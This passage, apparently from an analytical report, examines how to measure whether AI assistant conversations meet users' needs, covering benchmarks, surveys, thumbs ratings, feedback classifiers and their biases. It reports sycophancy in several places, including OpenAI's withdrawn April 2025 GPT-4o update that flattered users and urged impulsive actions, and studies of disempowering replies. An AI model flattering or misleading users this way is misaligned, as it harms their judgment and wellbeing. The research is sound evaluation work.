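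Across the 130 scenarios with a constraint, five models never displaced the user's goal, while Llama 3 8B, a small open model, did so 37.7% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 17.0% of cases and its successor GPT-5.4 in none. GPT-4o-mini did so in 32.3% of cases and its successor in 2.3%. This failure has nearly disappeared from some newer models, but people still use many older and smaller ones. The failure was most common in education (20.1%) and relationships (14.1%) and least common in legal questions (2.8%).

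The opposite failure has been more persistent. Some models gave a plan to users who wanted only empathy. DeepSeek-V3 never displaced a practical goal but offered unwanted solutions in 22.9% of the empathy scenarios, and Mistral 7B did so in 41.9%. In the fifth turn of the example conversation, a ten-step job search plan would have been the same mistake if the user only wanted to tell someone they were worn out, and the assistant's kind reply was right. If they wanted the plan, the kind reply displaced their practical goal.

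The benchmark avoids this ambiguity because each scenario comes with a written goal. That probably helps explain why two outside raters, who scored 191 of the replies, agreed so well. Their weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.89 for goal fidelity and 0.79 for displacement. Hicke and Tomlinson, by contrast, had to infer the task from the transcript, as anyone working with real logs must. Language models were less dependable raters even when given the goal. On displacement, agreement between the average scores of two model judges and those of the outside raters was only 0.49.

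The displacement score also doesn't measure whether the advice is correct. The wrong visa answer would score 0 because it contains no comforting sentences to delete. The feasibility scale could reflect the error, but only if the person who wrote the scenario had listed the filing deadline as a constraint.

The deletion test is still useful for real conversations, as long as the user has asked for something. It gives a labeler a definite question to answer about a warm reply without penalizing the warmth.

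### Learning without a fixed target

Someone who explores a subject has succeeded if they understand it better afterwards. The transcript can show whether the explanations were correct and whether the user's own attempts improved, but "I get it now" is only the user's opinion. Learning researchers therefore test people outside the conversation. *StudentBench* (2026) tested students before and after an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The second test had different questions, and the learning gain was the second score minus the first, in percentage points. By that measure, AI and human tutors prepared students equally well for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school.

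*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a classroom trial in which the advantage of AI-supported tutoring appeared only when students faced a new problem. A judge who stopped reading once the student solved the original problem would have missed that advantage.

Students' own impressions may not show whether a conversation helped them learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that about half of surveyed students say chatbots improve their learning, but that students hold biased beliefs in other educational settings. To compare the believed effect with the measured one, students in the experiment therefore estimated how many questions they had answered correctly and how many they would have answered correctly under the opposite condition.

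Most users who ask a general assistant about a subject such as the French Revolution will not take an exam on it, so an evaluator can check whether the assistant answered their questions correctly and at a suitable level. The evaluator should report the result as completion rather than learning. These conversations should not fail because the user could have learned more, since that is true of every subject.

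### Advice whose result comes later

A transcript can show whether advice fits the facts the user gave and mentions the obvious risks. People usually can't tell whether the advice worked until after the conversation, and their ratings can change a lot when they find out. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 participants shopped for products with the help of a chatbot. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on the chatbot for details they could not see. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

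One chatbot had been trained on feedback given right after the advice, and its average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65. The other had been trained on feedback given after a simulation of what happened next, and its rating barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71. Their first ratings were about equal, but the regret rate, which Liang and colleagues based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. The purchases were imaginary and the replies were written in advance, so the drop in ratings may be a different size with real advice. The reason for the drop probably still applies, because people who rate advice right away are rating their expectations.

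Measuring outcomes later still leaves some difficulties. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial of personal advice, 75% of the people who discussed a personal problem with the chatbot reported following its advice, but so did 59.5% of those who had only talked about hobbies, so the 75% partly reflects how readily people say yes. The timing of the measurement also mattered, because those who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group right after the chat but not two to three weeks later.

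A more specialized chatbot seems to have done better. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a sustained reduction in distress after one session. In that trial, 61.7% of the chatbot's users reported a sudden insight during the session, compared with 19.3% of a control group that only filled in surveys. Among those who answered again a week later, the figures were 55.7% and 22.8%. Neither trial could have measured these effects from transcripts alone.

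For ordinary logs, it seems best to judge the advice by what the assistant could have known at the time and to record the outcome as unknown. If the user comes back to say what happened, the evaluator can update the label.

### Creative work that stops when the user chooses

A story or a logo has no correct final version. The conversation succeeds if the user ends up with something they want to keep, and only the user can decide when that is. A labeler can find some evidence in the transcript by checking whether the latest draft follows the instructions and whether the requested changes are getting smaller, such as from a new plot to a single adjective. If the user asks for another complete rewrite and leaves after the reply, they may have been happy with it or given up. Copying the text or downloading the image would be better evidence, but transcripts usually don't record these actions.

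Completion labels are generous for text generation because almost any draft on the right subject does what the user asked. GPT-4o-mini gave text generation a completion rate of 94.4%, the highest of the nine request types that Hicke and Tomlinson distinguished. Rates can also be high for open-ended conversations in general. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a model rated 92.6% of participants' freely chosen conversations as achieving their purpose. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to distinguish a good assistant from a better one.

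### Choosing a label and a denominator

Suppose a classifier has a fourth label, "no clear goal". Out of 1,000 conversations, it labels 600 "complete", 150 "partial", 170 "failed" and 80 "no clear goal". The success rate depends on which conversations the evaluator counts.

| What counts as success | Out of | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All conversations | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
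| Complete | Conversations with a goal | 600 / 920 | 65% |
| Complete or partial | Conversations with a goal | 750 / 920 | 82% |

Without the fourth label, labelers would have to give the 80 conversations one of the other labels. A labeler who treats a greeting as a failure would report 60%, and one who treats it as a success would report 68%. Hicke and Tomlinson differed on this same choice.

Excluding conversations without a goal from the denominator makes the resolution rate more stable. If 120 more people send only "Hi" next month and nothing else changes, the rate over all conversations falls from 60% to 54%, while the rate over conversations with a goal stays at 65%. The exclusion also brings the rate closer to what resolution means, because an assistant can only meet a need if the user has one.

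Failures can be wrongly placed in the excluded group. A user who asks something vague, gets a confused reply and leaves may look like a user without a goal. If the classifier moved 40 of the 170 failures into that group, the success rate would rise from 65% to 68% (600 / 880) even though nobody had received better help. An evaluator who excludes these conversations should publish how many there were and have people read a sample of them. The label should also depend on whether the user wanted something from the assistant, not on whether the subject was emotional.

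A separate scale suits conversations in which the user wanted company or sympathy. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) had people read scenarios of verbal harassment and rate the replies from 1 to 7 on statements such as "I feel heard" and "I feel understood". Other statements asked whether the reply helped them cope, for example by making a plan. It makes sense to score feeling heard and coping separately, since a reply can achieve one without the other. *EmoHarbor* (2026) uses simulated users and rates their mood on a five-point scale, where 3 means the conversation went smoothly but the user felt no better. Such scores belong beside the success rate, because "5 out of 7 for feeling heard" and "65% resolved" can't be sensibly averaged.

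Asking the user is the most direct option. One question could establish whether the person who was worn out by the job search wanted sympathy or a plan, which rereading the conversation cannot do. If the assistant asks before it replies, the answer can improve the help as well as the label. But some users do not yet know what they want, and a person who has just typed "Hi" may find the question tiresome. If the assistant asks at the end instead, users may say that they had wanted whatever they received.

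## Asking users whether they got what they wanted

A user's own answer is the only evidence of resolution that comes directly from the person who needed help. How much it reveals depends on the question, when the user sees it, and who answers. The table lists five ways to ask.

| Instrument | What the answer mostly measures | When the user gives it | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether the user liked a reply | Any time after the reply appears | The few who choose to click |
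| One question, such as "Did this solve your problem?" | Whether the user believes the need was met | At the end of the session | People who see the question and don't dismiss it |
| Rating scale, such as 1 to 5 | How satisfied the user was | Usually at the end | The same people, or participants in a study |
| Goal stated beforehand and scored afterwards | Whether the user believes they reached that goal | Before and after the conversation | Mostly participants in a study |
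| Later survey | Whether the result held up, as far as the user knows | Days or weeks later | People the evaluator can still reach |

The user in the example conversation gave no rating. If they had been asked at the end whether the assistant solved their problem, they would have had to give a single answer covering the cover letter, the visa form and their bad mood, and they would probably have said yes. If they had been surveyed a month later, they would probably have answered differently about the visa.

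### How the question shapes the answer

A thumb doesn't answer any particular question. One user clicks because the reply was correct, and another because it was kind or quick.

A written question can be more specific, although many are not. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, its coding agent Claude Code sometimes shows users the question "How is Claude doing this session?" This asks for an opinion of the assistant, so a user could answer favorably after a pleasant session that left the bug unfixed. *Introducing: Code Canary* (Benenson, 2026) describes a feedback tool that asks developers whether the agent completed the task, how good the code was, and how many corrections they had to make. These questions are better for measuring resolution. The number of corrections also helps separate tasks that succeeded at once from those that succeeded only after the user corrected the agent.

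A rating scale gives more detail than a yes or no, but somebody has to decide which scores count as success. Suppose 100 users each give one score, and the results are 50 fives, 25 fours, 10 threes, 8 twos and 7 ones. The average is 4.03. The success rate is 50%, 75% or 85%, depending on whether the lowest score counted as success is five, four or three.

Users may also give lower satisfaction scores to an assistant that looks into their underlying need. In *Substance over Style* (2025), people tried several AI coaches. Their satisfaction showed no significant correlation with how well a coach helped them set specific, measurable goals, and it was lower when the coach explored why they wanted to change. An expert-style coach that asked many questions won only 3.22% of the comparisons. Yet one participant liked that this coach focused on work, the cause of their stress, instead of the symptom,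 waking at night.

Asking users to describe their goal makes their satisfaction ratings easier to interpret. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, used about 2,100 conversations between crowdworkers and an assistant. Each participant described their goal in their own words and rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. In one conversation, the assistant named the wrong episode of a television show and then failed to find the right one. The user wrote that they had wanted a casual conversation about what they were watching, but a labeler would probably have assumed that they wanted to identify the episode.

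That description is in the past tense, which suggests that the participant wrote it after the conversation. By then, a user may have adjusted the goal to fit the result. Writing the goal down first prevents this but can change the conversation. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which guidance and feedback from a chatbot helped people set better goals and make better plans, but did not make them more committed. If an assistant helps users state a goal before they begin, it may succeed more often simply because their requests are clearer. The evaluator also has to ask at the end whether the user still wants what they wrote down.

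When a conversation has several goals, an evaluator can ask the user about one chosen at random. *OnGoal* did this with 20 participants, who judged whether a reply satisfied the chosen goal and whether the assistant had satisfied it consistently throughout the conversation. Asking about one goal keeps the survey short. But a goal in a conversation with four goals is only a quarter as likely to be chosen as a goal that is the only one in its conversation, so its answer should count four times in a per-goal rate.

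Follow-up surveys need a comparison group. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial of personal advice, people who had followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. The difference was almost the same in the hobby group (0.98 points, compared with 1.00). Without that group, it would have looked like evidence that advice on personal problems helps. About 95% of the trial's participants answered the follow-up survey, but a company that emails its ordinary users weeks after a chat should expect far fewer to reply.

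### What a high share of thumbs up can hide

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) examined about 60,000 ChatGPT replies that users had rated and found that 86% of the ratings were thumbs up. The researchers included only replies after which the user wrote again, because they wanted to compare ratings with users' next messages. The sample therefore leaves out ratings from users who then left the conversation, and the researchers caution that it may not represent all conversations.

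Even a complete count of thumbs would give little information about the people who didn't click. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 conversations get a thumb and that 86% of the thumbs are up. That makes 172 thumbs up, 28 thumbs down, and 9,800 conversations with no rating. The true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 1.7% (172 / 10,000), if all the silent users were dissatisfied, to 99.7% ((172 + 9,800) / 10,000), if they were all satisfied.

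Neither extreme is plausible. A more useful question is how much more often satisfied users respond than dissatisfied ones. If u is the share of thumbs that are up, and satisfied users are k times as likely to respond, then

true share satisfied = (u / k) / (u / k + 1 − u)

| How often satisfied users respond, compared with dissatisfied users | True share satisfied when 86% of thumbs are up |
|---|---|
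| One third as often | 95% |
| Equally often | 86% |
| Three times as often | 67% |
| Five times as often | 55% |

In the third row, about 2.6% of satisfied users and 0.9% of dissatisfied users click. Although few users in either group click, this small difference in click rates moves the estimate by 19 percentage points. There is no way to work out k from the thumbs alone.

Comparing two versions of an assistant does not remove the problem, because the gap in response rates between satisfied and dissatisfied users can change too. If the true share of satisfied users stays at 67% but they become four times as likely to respond as dissatisfied users, instead of three, the share of thumbs up rises from 86% to 89%. A friendlier tone or a redesigned button could have that effect. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback features, argues that their design amplifies certain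 perspectives.

Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft collected a separate sample of 100,000 Copilot conversations that had at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Because rated conversations might differ greatly from the rest, they did most of their analysis on a random sample of all conversations. They used the ratings mainly to compare kinds of work and to check their completion labels.

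### Random prompting, weighting and bounds

The most effective remedy is to choose at random which users to ask. Claude Code has the mechanism this requires, a setting for the probability that its survey appears. The people asked will then resemble users in general, but those who answer may still differ from those who don't.

Suppose an assistant asks 1,000 randomly chosen users whether it met their need, 400 answer, and 300 of those say yes. The rate among those who answered is 75%. If everyone else would have said no, the rate among all 1,000 is 30%, and if everyone else would have said yes, it is 90%. These bounds are 60 points apart because 60% of the users did not answer. With a 2% response rate, the gap is 98 points no matter how many people use the product.

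A small survey with a high response rate is therefore better than a large one with a low response rate. If 450 out of 500 people answer, the missing answers leave a gap of only 10 points between the lowest and highest possible results, plus a sampling error of about 4 points either way. Surveying a million users with a 2% response rate yields 20,000 answers but a gap of 98 points. Getting a high response rate takes persistence, though, and asking users directly for feedback can be disruptive, as Liu, Zhang and Choi point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. An evaluator can limit the disruption by asking very few people and offering them something for their time.

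Weighting corrects for differences that the evaluator can observe. Suppose half of all conversations are about writing and half are about technical problems, but 80% of the answers come from writing conversations. If 90% of those answers are yes and 60% of the others are, the raw rate is 84%. Weighting the two kinds of conversation equally lowers it to 75%. This works only if, among people with the same kind of request, those who answer are as satisfied as those who don't. If frustrated users with technical problems close the window without answering, the weighted rate is still too high.

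An evaluator who can't improve the response rate can at least report a range for the satisfaction rate. If 86% of ratings are thumbs up, and the evaluator assumes that satisfied users respond between half and three times as often as dissatisfied ones, the range is 67% to 92%. The assumption is a guess, but readers can see it and substitute their own.

Investigating why users gave a rating introduces another source of bias. Claude Code's survey records only the rating. The user may then be asked to share the transcript with Anthropic, which receives it only if they agree. People working on confidential code will presumably agree less often, so the available transcripts come from a narrower group than the ratings do.

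### Errors that users miss and harm that comes later

None of these corrections helps when users are mistaken. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants imagined being patients, read answers from doctors or an AI, and rated how likely they were to follow the advice. The average rating was 3.68 for doctors' answers, 4.00 for accurate AI answers and 3.85 for inaccurate AI answers, and the differences were not statistically significant. Even if the participants had been real patients and had all answered a survey, their responses would not have revealed the inaccurate advice.

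Asking users later helps if they have discovered the mistake by then, as the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment had. The visa user would find out when the authorities rejected the form. But someone who got a wrong date for a historical event may never find out, and would give the same rating a year later. A survey should offer "I don't know yet" as an answer for users who have not yet acted on the advice.

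Flattery is especially hard to detect by asking users, because it can make a conversation feel more helpful. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters with an AI that was sycophantic (flattering and too quick to agree), neutral or challenging. People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but the sycophantic AI narrowed that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one. The change appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

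The researchers estimated that feeling understood accounted for 59% of the effect and finding the conversations helpful for 48% (the explanations overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100). If users had been asked "Was this helpful?" each week, they would therefore probably have favored the sycophantic AI throughout. The researchers did not randomly assign how understood people felt, so the evidence for these percentages is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect.

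### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training a model on such ratings can make it too sycophantic, as OpenAI learned in April 2025. For this reason, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

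OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favor agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

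Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a flattering model can do well on all three. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

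The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It also promised to treat behavior problems in a model as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user metrics look good.

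This account does not show how much of the problem the thumbs ratings caused, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. The episode does show that a model can please the users who test it and still be unfit for release. Better sampling would not have solved this, since the problem was what users liked and not only which users responded.

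The tendency continued after the update. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (March 2026) reported on a study in *Science* which found that chatbots giving personal advice tended to side with users, even when the users described harmful or illegal behavior.

### Ratings of conversations that may weaken users' judgment

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for a similar pattern in ordinary use. It studies "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, to adopt the assistant's moral judgments in place of their own, or to let it make decisions that depend on their values. For example, the assistant might confirm a user's belief that relatives are spying on them, declare a partner "toxic", or write a breakup message that the user sends unchanged. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in between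 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject.

To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a thumbs up more often than average. This held across subjects.

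The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. The share of thumbs up was again above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they appeared to have acted against their values or taken on a judgment that was not their own. Some users who had sent messages the assistant had drafted regretted it at once and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

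Users probably rate conversations lower once they notice harm, but the comparison is partly circular. The researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. The result for false beliefs is more informative, since those users showed little sign of having noticed a problem and rated the conversations favorably.

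The thumbs also don't establish that people prefer to be misled, because the data include only users who chose to rate, and nobody knows how those users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is trained to predict which replies people will prefer. It chose the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to get the assistant to take over. The replies it chose were disempowering about as often as the replies in general. A reward based on broader judgments may therefore avoid some of the bias in raw thumbs, although this one did little to discourage the behavior.

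### What only the user can report

Despite these problems, user reports contain information that no other measure has. Only the user knows whether an explanation made sense to them and whether a cover letter sounds like something they would write. A labeler can check the visa rules but has to guess at both.

Guesses about how users rated a conversation are often wrong. Gooding and Grefenstette gave a language model the full transcripts of pairs of conversations and tested whether it could tell which one the user had rated higher. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best method, which also used measurements of the conversations' timing and structure, was right 80% of the time.

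Users can also notice faults that a company's own checks miss. For about two months in early 2026, many developers complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic eventually explained that three separate faults in the software around the models had affected users, though the models themselves had not changed, according to a summary by the software developer Willison (2026). One fault was a bug in a change made on March 26. The change was meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

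The people who complained were not a random sample, so their number could not show what share of sessions had gone wrong. But they were right that something had gone wrong, and a company can start looking for a bug without a representative sample.

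## Reading success from what users do next

Most users never rate a reply. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that 1–3% of users click thumbs up or down. But many users write another message, which often contains clues about how the last reply went. These clues take no extra effort from the user and appear in ordinary logs. Their weakness is that people write the next message to get something done, and seldom to give feedback on the previous reply.

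### Five kinds of follow-up

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted these clues into five types. One of the researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models, and removed those that were offensive or not in English. Of the 223 that remained, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in total.

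| What the user does | Cases | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 | The reply missed the point | The user may have changed their mind after seeing a good reply |
| Points out an error and corrects it | 18 | The reply was wrong in a known way | The "correction" may be a new requirement, or the user may be mistaken |
| Points out an error without correcting it | 13 | The reply was wrong | The user may be mistaken, and nobody can tell what they objected to |
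| Asks for clarification | 24 | Something was missing | The user may be curious about a good answer |
| Praises or thanks the assistant | 9 | The reply helped | The user may be polite, or may not have noticed an error |

A lack of thanks is poor evidence of failure. Only 9 of the 101 cases were praise, which did not surprise the researchers, because users gain little from thanking a model but can get a better answer by correcting it.

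Negative follow-ups are also weaker evidence than they look. A later paper, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The first recipe was a reasonable answer to the original request, even though the follow-up looks like a correction. The researchers had a language model decide which negative follow-ups in real conversations would apply to anyone who asked the same question. It judged that 47.9% would, and a person who reviewed 165 of its decisions marked 86.1% as correct. So roughly half of negative follow-ups may reflect one user's preferences rather than a fault in the reply.

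Requests for clarification are hard to tell apart from new questions. In one conversation, a user asked a chatbot how it worked, got an answer, and then asked whether they could make a copy of it on their own computer. The 2024 study's automatic labeler marked this as a request for clarification, but the researcher had read it as a new request. Both readings are defensible, but the choice affects the measurement because only a request for clarification counts against the reply.

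Praise can be misleading even when it is honest. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read some of these conversations, they found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. These users got what they wanted, but a company would not want to count such responses as good service.

A single message can also suggest both that an answer succeeded and that it fell short. One user in Liu and colleagues' data called an answer good and asked the model to continue from step 17. The researchers gave each message one label, using a fixed order of priority. This affected only 5 messages, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the user's need was met should probably record both the praise and the request.

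### SPUR and WildFeedback

An evaluator can derive the signs of satisfaction from conversations that users have rated, instead of deciding in advance which follow-ups matter. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) introduces Microsoft's method for this, SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics). GPT-4 is given conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down and repeatedly summarizes what distinguishes them, until it has one list of criteria for satisfaction and another for dissatisfaction. A model then checks new conversations against both lists. SPUR shows which criteria produced the score, unlike a method that outputs only a number.

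A prompt in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) shows how the second step can work. The model receives the two numbered lists and the conversation, and must return the numbers of the criteria that apply, a verdict of satisfied or dissatisfied, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a one-sentence reason. The prompt offers no neutral verdict, although many users express no opinion. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) compared SPUR with other methods on data that had a neutral category, so it had to treat scores within a certain distance of zero as neutral. The share of neutral conversations then depends on the distance the researchers choose.

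Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, adapted SPUR's criteria to label individual user messages in WildChat. They used nine criteria for satisfaction:

- thanking the assistant
- learning something
- following its suggestions
- praising it
- sharing personal details
- joking with it
- acknowledging an explanation
- ending on a positive note
- saying that the replies are getting better

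The nine for dissatisfaction were:

- expressing annoyance
- asking for a revision
- pointing out a factual error
- having unrealistic expectations
- not responding to the assistant's questions
- implying that it ignored the request
- noticing a drop in quality
- wanting more detail
- wanting a different style

To test GPT-4's labels, four expert annotators labeled 50 conversations containing more than 500 messages. At least two annotators labeled each conversation. They agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.70 for satisfaction and 0.54 for dissatisfaction. GPT-4 agreed with their final labels at 0.69 and 0.50, so it matched them almost as well as another person would have.

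GPT-4's errors differed between the two lists, however. For satisfaction, it found 74% of the messages that the experts had marked, and 73% of its flags were right, so its misses and false alarms roughly canceled out. For dissatisfaction, 83% of its flags were right, but it found only 48% of the messages that the experts had marked. If 100 messages expressed satisfaction and 300 expressed dissatisfaction, GPT-4 would report about 100 and 174, so a ratio of 1 to 3 would appear as about 1 to 1.7.

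Across WildChat, GPT-4 flagged 8,186 messages as satisfied and 27,711 as dissatisfied. If its error rates were the same as in the test, the true number of dissatisfied messages would be about 48,000. But the label "dissatisfied" is too strong for many of them. In the experts' labels, 50.4% of the dissatisfaction signals were requests for a revision, which users also make of drafts they like, and only 18.6% were factual errors.

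How much feedback an evaluator finds depends heavily on the definition. GPT-4 found signals of either kind in about 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations. Liu and colleagues applied the five types by hand to 34 WildChat conversations and counted 30 of the 34 second messages as feedback. Even if GPT-4 missed half of the cases, that would not explain so large a gap, which probably comes mainly from how readily an ordinary next step counts as a comment on the previous one under each scheme.

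Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, used SPUR to study 25,033 Bing Copilot conversations. They scored each conversation from −100 to 100 by subtracting its dissatisfaction score from its satisfaction score. A language model also rated the expertise of the user and the assistant on a five-step scale. When the user was at least one step more expert than the assistant, the average score was negative. This held mainly for complex tasks, and the gap in expertise explained only about 11% of the variation in scores.

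The researchers suggest that experts are dissatisfied with replies below their level. Experts may also notice errors that beginners miss. The model rated 63.9% of users as novices, so if the second explanation is even partly right, the scores are too generous for most of the sample.

Palta and colleagues also measured engagement by counting the words users wrote. Beginners wrote relatively more when the assistant replied at a beginner's level, but their satisfaction scores were higher when it replied like an expert. Word counts and SPUR would therefore lead an evaluator to recommend different assistants.

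### The signals in the example conversation

The table applies WildFeedback's criteria to the example conversation. The labels are a guess at what a careful model would choose.

| The assistant's reply | What the user does next | Likely label | How good the reply was |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cover letter | Asks for a shorter one | Dissatisfied (revision, style) | Probably fine |
| Shorter letter | Asks about the visa form | None | Fine |
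| Wrong visa answer | Writes "ok thanks" | Satisfied (thanks, acknowledgment) | Wrong, and possibly harmful |
| Good-luck wish | Says the job search is wearing them out | None, or satisfied (personal details) | Fine |
| Kind reply | Leaves | None | Unknown |

The two clearest labels, the complaint and the thanks, are both misleading. The complaint comes from a user who cared enough about the letter to want it improved, and the thanks are for the wrong answer.

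"Ok thanks" is weak evidence even of satisfaction. People write it to close a subject, to be polite, or because they have decided to look elsewhere. It would be stronger evidence if the user had already tried the advice, as in "thanks, the office accepted the form", or had said what they understood, which a labeler could then check. If they had written "ok thanks, so I'll send it in my second week", anyone who knew the rules would have seen the problem.

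### OpenAI's Interaction Quality classifier

The largest published measurement of this kind comes from OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT, in which Chatterji and colleagues took one user message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. GPT-5 received each message along with up to ten earlier messages and the next two. It labeled the interaction good, bad or unknown based on signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in what the user wrote next. OpenAI has not published the labeling prompt.

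Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. Excluding unknown interactions, the share of good ones rose from about 75% to just over 80%. The ratio of good to bad interactions was above seven for self-expression, which includes small talk and personal reflection, but 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia, which is mostly about images.

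ChatGPT may have improved, but people were also using it for different things. Between July 2024 and June 2025, requests to produce something, such as an email or code, fell from about 46% of messages to 35%. Requests for information or advice, which have a higher ratio of good to bad, rose to 52%. Technical help, which has a low ratio, fell from 12% of messages to about 5%. But multimedia grew from 2% to just over 7%, which would have lowered the overall ratio. Without the ratio for each subject over time, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise was due to better replies.

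The ratio is also the reverse of what the other studies found. In WildFeedback, dissatisfied messages outnumbered satisfied ones by more than three to one, and the LMSYS sample had 92 negative cases and 9 positive ones. ChatGPT's models were newer, and many LMSYS users were testing models rather than trying to get something done. But these differences alone seem unlikely to explain why the ChatGPT ratio is four to one positive, so OpenAI's classifier presumably doesn't count every request for a change as a complaint.

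To validate the classifier, three people labeled 149 messages from WildChat. The average kappa between pairs of labelers was only 0.20. The classifier's kappa with their majority label was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.27), barely distinguishable from chance. Agreement was higher on whether a message was related to work, with a kappa of 0.66 among the labelers and 0.83 between the model and their majority label.

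The labelers' limited information may be part of the reason. They saw the user's message, a one-sentence summary of what came before, and the user's next message, but not the assistant's reply. OpenAI left the replies out because they are long and can take an expert to evaluate. Without the reply, a labeler who reads "what about the second one?" cannot tell whether the user is curious or is pointing out an omission. In the visa example, even a labeler who knew the rules could not have seen that the answer was wrong.

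OpenAI kept the classifier, arguing that the kappas were low mainly because satisfaction is hard to infer from text. As a second check, Chatterji and colleagues compared the classifier's labels with their sample of about 60,000 thumbs ratings. After a thumbs up, a good label was 9.5 times as likely as a bad one. After a thumbs down, the two were about equally likely.

The classifier therefore picks up some signal, but its bad labels are unreliable. Suppose 100 rated replies include 86 with a thumbs up and 14 with a thumbs down. If we set aside the unknown labels for now, the classifier would label about 78 of the 86 good and 8 bad. It would label 7 of the 14 good and 7 bad. More than half of the bad labels (8 of 15) would be on replies that the user had rated favorably. Good labels are more reliable, since 78 of 85 would match a thumbs up, but guessing "thumbs up" every time would be right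 for 86 of 100.

Among people who rated a reply, those whose next message expressed no opinion (labeled "unknown") were split about evenly between thumbs up and thumbs down, even though only 14% of all ratings were thumbs down. An evaluator who drops the unknown cases would therefore discard a group with an unusually large share of unhappy users. This may not hold for people who never rate anything, but it is a reason not to assume that users in the unknown cases were satisfied.

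### Expressed complaints and unexpressed satisfaction

OpenAI's labelers agreed at 0.20, far below the figures in the other studies. Two people agreed at 0.65 on whether a message in the LMSYS sample contained feedback, and Liu and colleagues' annotators agreed at 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or absent. The samples differ, and those annotators could read the assistant's replies, but the questions were also different. Annotators can judge from a message's words whether the user called the reply wrong, but in most messages they can't tell whether the user was satisfied.

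When a user expresses an opinion, it is usually clear whether it is praise or a complaint. The 2024 study's automatic labeler never labeled one as the other. Its errors were in deciding whether a message was feedback at all. It flagged 134 cases, of which 58 were correct, and missed 43 of the 101 that the researcher had found.

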